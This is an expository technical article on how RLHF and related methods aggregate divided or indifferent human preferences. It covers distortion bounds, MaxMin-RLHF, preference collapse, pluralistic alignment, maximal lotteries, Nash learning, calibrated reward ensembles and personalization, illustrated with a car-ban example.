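Noisy choices can protect the minority. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, someone who gains $\Delta$ from a response picks it with probability $\sigma(\kappa\Delta)$, where $\kappa$ measures how closely choices follow utilities. At $\kappa = 5$, the majority's choices are close to random, while the minority almost always votes for the grants, so leaving the grants out gets 45% of the votes. At $\kappa = 20$, the majority chooses more reliably, and that share rises to 58%.

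### Why anonymous labels do not reveal the average

Even noisy labels are not enough to recover average utility. Suppose 32.4% of annotators prefer one response by a reward gap of 4, and 67.6% prefer the other by a gap of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labels should split 50–50, just as they would if every annotator were indifferent, even though the first response's average reward is 0.62 higher. This happens because the logistic function flattens out, so a gap of 4 shifts an annotator's choice probability away from 50% by less than four times as much as a gap of 1.

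Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average reward when there are at least two responses and two types of user. The proof covers any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with reward. Ge and colleagues could recover the average from such comparisons only because they made stronger assumptions about people's utilities and the available questions.

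Linking two labels to the same person allows a partial correction. If $\Delta$ is a user's reward gap between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, then the share who prefer the first response is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\Delta)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term, as if every user had the average gap. The second term needs the variance across users, which standard estimators can recover from paired labels but not from anonymous ones. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction in a small simulation with three equally common types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured compromises between the types' favourite responses, while the corrected version favoured the responses that two of the types liked most, which also had the highest average reward.

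A developer who has a label from every type on every pair can recover the average exactly. If $k$ types choose independently under the Bradley–Terry model, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer } y)}{P(\text{all prefer } y')} = \prod_{u=1}^{k} \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_k}$$

because $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t) = e^t$. Among unanimous labels, the log odds are therefore $k$ times the average gap. Shirali and colleagues build a loss on this fact, and it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. Surprisingly, they also prove that when there are more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the right one must ignore those pairs too.

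Using only the pairs that every type labels the same way wastes a lot of data. If ten types all chose at random, they would agree on one pair in 512 on average. The method also depends on people being inconsistent. If each group always answered a given pair the same way, opposed groups would never agree on a contested pair, and the developer would learn nothing about it.

In a test with Llama-3-8B, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. For each pair, they redrew the simulated answers until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people. Training on these unanimous labels raised the reward model's agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%.

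As a more practical alternative, they suggest training one reward model for each type and averaging the scores. This uses all the labels, but the developer must know or be able to infer the types, and the scores need a common scale. Poddar and colleagues, who infer each user's preferences from a few of that user's labels, found that the size of the learned rewards could vary widely between users and disrupt training, so they bounded and rescaled the rewards. When a developer averages the rewards, rescaling also changes how much each user counts. The time annotators take to answer may also indicate how strong their preferences are, and Halpern and colleagues mention it as a signal that ordinary labels discard.

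### Distortion

If the developer cannot find the best average, she can still ask how far from it she might end up. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by comparing a method's result with the best possible one:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest average utility of any policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

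A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable utility. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model with the same $\kappa$, and that the developer has unlimited labels. If each user gives one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

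The proof uses a population that looks evenly divided on every pair. For $\kappa = 10$, suppose that 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other. The other 95.2% get nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority nearly always votes for A, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half of the time, so the votes split 50–50 whenever A is compared with another response. Comparisons among the other responses also split evenly, because everyone is indifferent between them. The labels therefore don't distinguish A from the other responses, even though its average utility is five times as high as any of theirs. With many responses to choose from, a method that can only guess will rarely pick A.

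$D(\kappa)$ is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between zero and the largest possible difference in utility. The more the curve flattens, the less a strong preference counts per unit of utility than a weak one.

Standard training does worse. If the penalty for leaving the reference policy is negligible, the trained policy always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is above $D(\kappa)$ and at most $D(\kappa)^2$:

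| $\kappa$ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large $\kappa$, the distortion of standard training is at least about $\kappa$, which is about twice the best possible. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on pairwise preferences without first reducing them to scores, achieves $D(\kappa)$ exactly.

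The gap becomes much larger when the policy has to stay near the reference policy. Suppose again that $\kappa = 10$, and nearly everyone gets 1 from response C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. Two users in 10,000 get 1 from B and nothing from A or C. C appears in the comparisons 100,000 times as often as A or B, but the reference policy almost never produces it, so in effect training can only shift the policy between A and B. In 100,000 comparisons with C, B wins about 25 times, because of the few users who like it, and A wins about 22 times. B therefore gets the higher score and the policy moves towards it, even though A's average utility is 500 times as high.

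Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, while Nash learning still achieves $D(\kappa)$. The construction requires comparisons between responses that differ greatly from the reference policy's outputs, and they do not know how bad standard training can get when the two match. Distortion also describes the worst possible population, so a high value does not mean that real users lose this much.

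### Training for the worst-off group

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind made an early attempt to select a language model's output by applying a chosen welfare function to a reward model's predictions. They asked people in small groups in the UK to each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters then wrote 16 candidate statements that the group might agree on. A reward model used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each statement. The welfare function combined the predictions for each statement into a score, and the system selected the statement with the highest score.

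When the system maximised the average, participants preferred its statements to those of a prompted language model more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers silently left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the statement.

The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest agreement within groups. One possible reason is that a statement written to win general agreement will often do well under all the functions. Another is that Bakker and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of statements rated by the same person, although they assumed for simplicity that predicted agreement is comparable between people. Such pairs don't show whether one person's score of 2 is better or worse than another's, which is the comparison the worst-off rule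 needs.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) built the worst-off rule into reinforcement learning. The developer fixes the number of groups, and each group gets its own reward model. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes her labels most probable, retrains each model on its annotators' labels, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise that score.

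Chakraborty and colleagues motivate MaxMin-RLHF with what they call an impossibility result. A policy trained on everyone's pooled labels falls short of the best policy for a given group by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. But when groups' preferences conflict, any single policy for everyone, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, must fall short of the best policy for some group.

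The result also leaves open the possibility that one score per response is enough. By the minimax theorem, if training could reach the exact optimum, the policy that does best for the worst-off group would also be the best policy for some weighted sum of the groups' rewards. A single reward model could represent that sum. The weights would depend on which groups are hardest to satisfy, not on their size, so pooled labels would not produce them.

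In the first experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews from GPT-2 and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review could please everyone because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, but no single response could please both supporters and opponents of a car ban.

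A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and users simulated by GPT-4, in three datasets with two groups each. The algorithm sorted all the users into the right groups after four rounds. An ordinary reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when they were divided 10 to 1. The next table shows how often each trained model beat the original Tulu2-7B, with the larger group's result before the smaller group's where their sizes differ:

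| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

When one group was ten times as large as the other, the smaller group preferred the original model in all three datasets. MaxMin-RLHF learned from groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the middle row, which it beats by about 1 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4 judged answers to only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The harm to a small group is therefore clearer than the benefit of MaxMin-RLHF over training on a balanced dataset.

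### Small groups, extreme groups and where to draw the lines

The worst-off rule ignores a group's size. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to Group 2, everyone else belongs to Group 1, and Group 1 gets only 0.1 from N. The rule still picks N, although P has an average utility of 0.999 and N has 0.101. A defender of the rule can reply that a group shouldn't get the worst answer just because it is small, and that its share of the annotators may understate its share of the users. A developer who finds the result absurd can use a milder isoelastic function. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the function picks P in this case, but it picks N when the groups have their original shares of 40%, 30% and 30%.

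If one group gets almost nothing from any response, it is always the worst off, so a rule that favors the worst-off group will follow its slightest preference, whatever the other groups prefer. To avoid this, the developer can compare each group's utility with the highest utility that group could have had, so that a group that is hard to please no longer automatically ranks lowest.

The result also depends on how she draws the groups. When Group 1's utility for N is 0.1, the worst-off rule picks N. If she merges Groups 2 and 3, their joint average is 0.45 for P and 0.95 for N. The lowest group utility is then 0.45 for P and 0.1 for N, so the rule picks P. No annotator's utilities have changed, and the population's averages are still 0.67 for P and 0.61 for N. MaxMin-RLHF can have this problem because the developer sets the number of groups before training.

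*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't require the developer to choose a single way of dividing people into groups. She can name as many groups as she likes in advance, and they may overlap, so one person can count as a young user, a rural user and a driver. The algorithm compares each group's average utility with the highest average any fixed policy could give it. With enough users, it guarantees every group a distortion of at most $D(\kappa)$, even if each user answers only one comparison. The number of users needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population.

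Brodkey and colleagues tested this by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Both figures are small compared with the theoretical limits, though preferences among coffees may conflict less than political ones.

The guarantee requires a policy that receives each user's group memberships as input and can vary its responses accordingly. Suppose two equally large groups each get a utility of 1 from their own favourite response and 0 from the other group's. Any policy that treats everyone alike has an average utility of 0.5, while one that uses group membership can reach 1.

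## What the assistant says when groups are split or indifferent

An assistant usually doesn't know which group a user belongs to, so one policy has to answer everyone. How often it gives each answer depends on the reward gap and on the reference policy. By the formula for the optimal policy, the odds of one response against another after training are

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}$$

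### Equal scores keep the old odds

If two responses have the same score, the exponential factor is 1 and the odds between them don't change. Suppose the reference policy gives P 10% of the time, N 30% and Q 60%, and training then gives P and N the same score and Q a much lower one. Q becomes very rare, while P rises to about 25% and N to about 75%. N is still three times as common as P. That ratio comes from the text and example answers that shaped the reference policy, not from the annotators who compared P with N.

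If a developer scores two responses equally to stay neutral, the assistant therefore keeps any leaning the earlier model had. To make the assistant give P and N equally often, she would have to score P higher than N by $\frac{\log 3}{\beta}$, which is 0.11 when $\beta = 10$. Keeping the earlier model's odds does no harm to people who are indifferent between P and N, but if people are split, one side gets its preferred answer three times as often as the other.

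### Small gaps grow

In the car example, ordinary training on all three responses scored N about 0.32 above P. If the reference policy gives P and N equally often, the effect of that gap depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds of N against P | N's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |
| 10 | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| 30 | about 15,000 to 1 | 99.99% |

At $\beta = 10$, the 40% of annotators who prefer P would get it about once in 25 answers.

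For a pair fitted alone, the pattern is simple. If a fraction $p$ of annotators prefer $y$, the fitted gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the odds become

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

Training multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by the annotators' odds raised to the power $\beta$. The assistant's answers match the annotators' split only if $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer. With equal starting odds and $\beta = 2.6$, a 70–30 split among annotators becomes a 90–10 split in the assistant's answers.

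### Preference collapse and a regularizer that matches shares

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually disregards the minority's preferences. In the paper's example, 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. The reward model correctly scores the first slightly higher, and a policy that maximises reward without any penalty gives that response every time.

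The usual Kullback–Leibler penalty slows the collapse but brings in the reference policy's bias. If annotators divide evenly between two responses and the reference policy produces them at a ratio of 9 to 1, the trained policy still produces them at 9 to 1. Xiao and colleagues stress that the bias remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They show that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with others from the same broad family does not remove it. Stopping training early doesn't either, because the policy that optimises the training objective is itself biased.

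Their remedy replaces the penalty with the negative logarithm of the policy's own probability:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi(y|x)$ is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. To see what this objective favours, write $Z$ for the sum of $e^{r(x,y)}$ over all responses. The objective then equals

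$$\log Z - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{Z}e^{r(x,\cdot)}\right)$$

The divergence is never negative, so the best policy is the one that makes it zero, $\pi(y|x) = e^{r(x,y)}/Z$. This formula no longer includes the reference policy. The odds of $y$ over $y'$ are then $e^{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}$, the same odds that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for an annotator's choice between them.

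For language, Xiao and colleagues apply the method only to responses that resemble natural text. Compared with standard training, it reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Both policies still fall well short of matching that distribution. The method was also designed to reduce this divergence, which compares the policy with a reward model's predictions rather than with people.

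The difference matters when the reward model is wrong about annotators' preferences. With the scores from the car example, the matching policy would give N 53% of the time, P 39% and Q 8%. If each annotator instead voted for a favourite, and Group 3 split its votes evenly, P would get 55%, N 45% and Q nothing. The policy reproduces the reward model's errors about P and N. It also sometimes gives Q, which argues against the ban, although all 100 annotators prefer the balanced answer to Q. This happens because Bradley–Terry scores never make a response's probability exactly zero.

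### How annotation choices change a trained model

These formulas describe policies that training reaches only in theory. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), tested what happens in practice when a developer changes the annotators or how she records and combines their answers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated each response for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs. About three people rated each pair, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

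The team then trained seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of these ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

In the first experiment, each model learned from one social group's ratings. Training on liberals' ratings gave an emotional awareness score 0.049 higher than training on conservatives', and training on White participants' ratings gave one 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings gave a toxicity score 0.035 lower than training on men's. These demographic groups differ from annotator groups whose members all rank responses the same way. Agreement about toxicity within each demographic group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

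Two further experiments varied the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement. The table shows how far each version of the data reduced toxicity compared with the untrained model:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Agree or disagree only, neutral answers dropped | −0.198 |
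| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority rating for each response | −0.158 |
| First rater's answer only | −0.146 |
| Responses with unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. The method of combining ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. The five-point scale did 22% better than the two-point one, but the two-point version also dropped every neutral answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the coarser scale.

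Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but their results more strongly support the narrower claim that much of the benefit comes from keeping the strength of the ratings. Averaging removes the disagreement about each response, as a majority vote does, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average still moves when one rater answers "strongly agree". The amount of data also varied, since only about 15% of the responses had unanimous ratings.

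The last experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers against one another. When the models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. All four experiments treat less toxicity and more emotional awareness as better for everyone. They show that handling disagreement differently changes a model's behaviour, but they don't measure whether any group of users got more of what it wanted.

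### Three aims for an assistant that serves many groups

Whether an assistant handles a split well depends on what the developer wants from it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses to organise research on the subject:

- Overton pluralism means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it.
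- Steerable pluralism means adapting faithfully to a given perspective, such as a school of thought, a culture or a particular user's values.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

A single reward can serve the Overton aim, because Sorensen and colleagues accept a single response that combines all the reasonable answers. In the car example, N comes close to this, and ordinary training gives it the highest score. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF may push models towards such answers to the extent that users prefer them. Under majority labels, though, P would score highest, so a developer who relies on annotators' labels has no guarantee of a balanced assistant. She can instead directly reward responses for covering the reasonable answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains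 a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise their outputs.

One reward model can support steering if the prompt includes the perspective, because the model can score the same text differently in each context. When a user writes that she supports the ban and wants help making the case, the model can score P above N, and it can do the reverse for a user who asks for an overview. Steering doesn't help when the prompt only asks whether the city should ban cars. The developer must also decide which perspectives the assistant may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined groups invite stereotypes.

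In principle, a single reward can also produce any distribution of answers, as long as the reference policy gives each of them some probability. If the target is $q(y|x)$, the developer can set

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

and the optimal policy is exactly $q$. Suppose she wants P 55% of the time and N 45%, with equal starting odds and $\beta = 10$. The gap must then be 0.020, a tenth of what a Bradley–Terry fit to that pair would give. If she later trains from a different reference policy, she needs different scores. Scores like these no longer measure how good people think a response is, and ordinary training on comparisons would not produce them.

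Distributional pluralism is most useful for simulating a population, for example to test a survey. For a general assistant, it is unclear which population the answers should match, and for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people would give each answer. Sorensen and colleagues also note that a common but harmful opinion would appear often unless the developer first limits the answers to reasonable ones.

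### A balanced answer and a varied policy

An assistant that always gives N and one that gives P half the time and Q the other half could both seem even-handed across a million conversations. But everyone who asks the first assistant sees both sides of the argument, while anyone who asks the second once sees a case for only one side.

Maximising a reward can favour the first assistant but does not reward variety in itself. A policy's average reward is $\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)$, a weighted average of the scores, so a mixture cannot have a higher average reward than its highest-scoring response. Any variety in the optimal policy comes from the penalty or from ties for the highest score.

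A balanced answer may give weak positions the same standing as strong ones if the developer defines the range of reasonable answers badly. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each position has, although language models in 2024 did this poorly. Balance also does little for people who are indifferent. If nobody cares whether a recipe uses bullet points or numbered steps, including both versions only makes the answer longer.

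### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Some researchers skip the score and choose the distribution of answers directly from the pairwise shares. A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in the 1960s, and the economist Peter Fishburn later developed it. We can define it with a game in which two players each choose a response and the payoff is the share of people who prefer the first player's choice minus the share who prefer the second's. For the car example, the first player's payoffs are:

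| First player's response | Against P | Against N | Against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| N | −0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Q | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0 |

A player may also choose at random with fixed probabilities. The maximal lottery is the set of probabilities $p$ that makes her worst possible average payoff as high as it can be:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{y'}\;\sum_{y} p(y)\,\big[P(y\succ y') - P(y'\succ y)\big]$$

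Always choosing P guarantees a player an average payoff of at least 0. If she gives any probability to N or Q, an opponent who always chooses P wins on average. The maximal lottery therefore puts all its weight on P, which wins by 40 to 30, and would do the same if P won by 51 to 49. When one response wins every contest, a maximal lottery gives the minority's preferred responses no probability, so the training target is itself what Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. A maximal lottery mixes responses when majorities form a cycle.

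It can also mix them in an exact tie. Suppose P and N had equal support and each beat Q. Any mixture of P and N, including all P or all N, would then guarantee a payoff of 0, so the definition allows any of them.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by making policies compete. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a method of this kind by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. They created 2,048 comparisons from the population in which blue beats red and green head to head, while red has the highest Borda score. The model trained with standard RLHF answered "red" almost every time, and the one trained with the lottery method answered "blue". When the researchers removed green from the data, the RLHF model switched to "blue" and the lottery model still answered "blue". When preferences among the three colours formed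 a cycle, the lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one. These tests confirm the theory, but they used synthetic preferences and one-word answers, so they provide little evidence about longer responses.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count indifference as half a win for each response. They prove that forcing annotators to choose leads to the same lottery if indifferent annotators pick either response with equal probability. Otherwise, the lottery can change. For example, if the 30 indifferent annotators in the car example all chose N, the lottery would move entirely from P to N.

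In practice, developers also add a penalty that keeps the policy near the reference policy. If $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, each player's best reply to an opponent who plays $\pi^*$ has the same form as the optimal policy in RLHF, with the chance of beating the opponent in place of the score:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}$$

With $\tau = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives all three responses equally often, the result is 59% P, 39% N and 2% Q, whereas the lottery always gives the same response. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee against distortion, but with the penalty, if P and N have equal chances against the policy, their odds are still the reference policy's odds.

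### Ensembles that reproduce the annotators' division

A developer can also train several reward models that disagree with one another as often as people do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated. Each reward model has a weight and votes for the response it scores higher. If $\hat p$ is the weighted share of votes for the first response in a pair and $p^*$ is the share of annotators who prefer it, the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-calibrated when

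$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

on average over prompts and pairs of responses. The developer doesn't need to know who gave which label or define any groups.

A small ensemble is enough in theory. If each of $k$ reward models copied the preferences of a randomly drawn annotator, the expected squared error for a pair would be $\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{k}$, which is at most $\frac{1}{4k}$. Twenty-five reward models would bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, however large the population is. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

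The practical method builds the ensemble one model at a time. The first reward model learns to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response. Each later model learns from the remaining error, and the method adjusts the weights of all the models after each addition. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer P to Q. A single model that ranks P above Q predicts 100%, which is 30 points too high, so the next model learns to rank Q above P. Weights of 0.7 on the first model and 0.3 on the second then reproduce the split exactly.

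The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight models from Llama-3-8B on four datasets, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and one that used reward models in place of human annotators. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single reward that always picks one side, and the improvement tapered off at around six models. Such a reward is easy to beat where people are divided, because its error is at least 0.25 on an evenly split pair. A Bradley–Terry model could also predict 50% by giving both responses the same score. The ensemble's advantage is that each member can train a policy with a definite preference, so the policies together preserve the disagreement.

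Halpern and colleagues also worry about extreme rewards in the ensemble. They prove that a developer can remove these outliers from a well-calibrated ensemble with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak when annotators disagree a lot. In HelpSteer2, an average of 74% of annotators chose the majority's response, so every reward disagrees with a random annotator at least 26% of the time. At one setting of the theorem, a reward counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with annotators more than 78% of the time, and such rewards could still make up half of the ensemble.

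Once the developer has the policies, she can show a user answers from all of them, combine the answers into one statement, let the user choose a policy, or draw a policy at random for each request. To see how different the policies might be, the researchers had each reward model pick the best of 100 answers to the same prompt. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five reward models they show picked cautious, neutral answers that differed in tone and emphasis. A calibrated ensemble may therefore preserve differences in style without ever taking opposite sides. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions.

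### Why pairwise shares still confuse a split with indifference

Maximal lotteries and calibrated ensembles both start from the pairwise shares, so each gives the same result for an even split as for general indifference.

The car example shows what happens to Group 3. Counting each tie as half a win, only one mixture of strict rankings reproduces all three pairwise shares:

- 55% rank P over N over Q.
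- 15% rank N over P over Q.
- 30% rank N over Q over P.

Nobody in the population strictly ranks N over P over Q. The ensemble divides Group 3 into 15 people who prefer P and 15 who prefer N. Halpern and colleagues assume that a reward model never gives two responses exactly the same score, and they left out the tie labels in MultiPref. As a result, no model in their ensembles represents indifference. Adding more models would improve the match to the shares but wouldn't correct this.

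### Personalized rewards

Personalization gives each user her own reward function. Training a separate model for everyone would take far more data than most users supply, so the usual methods share most of the model. One approach combines a few common reward functions with weights for each user:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

The developer estimates the weights from a few of the user's choices. Members of Group 1 would then get P, and members of Group 2 would get N. A Group 3 user's scores for P and N would be equal, so the reference policy would determine which one she gets, but she has no preference between them.

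The estimates may be poor for someone who has made only a few choices. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold. Supporters of the ban, for example, would keep receiving arguments for it. Some researchers want limits on how far an assistant may adapt. For the same reason, the work on calibrated ensembles favours a few shared perspectives over a separate reward for every user.

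### What each group gets

The next table shows how often each group would get a response that it ranks first. The reference policy gives P, N and Q equally often, and each policy in the ensemble always gives its favourite response:

| Method | Group 1 gets P | Group 2 gets N | Group 3 gets P or N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, $\beta = 10$ | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Matching regularizer | 39% | 53% | 92% |
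| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nash learning with penalty, $\tau = 0.1$ | 59% | 39% | 98% |
| Calibrated ensemble, drawn at random | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Accurate personalization | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Group 3 does well under every method because it is satisfied with either P or N. Groups 1 and 2 want different answers, so without personalization one group's figure can rise only if the other's falls or the assistant gives Q less often. The methods that mix answers divide the loss between the two groups, but a user who asks only once either gets her favourite or doesn't. In the table, N also counts as a complete failure for Group 1, though its members may like it nearly as much as P.

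A developer who sees a 50–50 record and cannot tell whether people are split or indifferent can make two mistakes, with different consequences. If she treats indifferent people as split, she wastes effort collecting information about users, or training several policies, to choose between answers they like equally. This can also make the assistant less predictable. If she treats opposed groups as indifferent, the reference policy determines which answer they get. If that policy favours N by 9 to 1, the half that prefers P gets it only 10% of the time.
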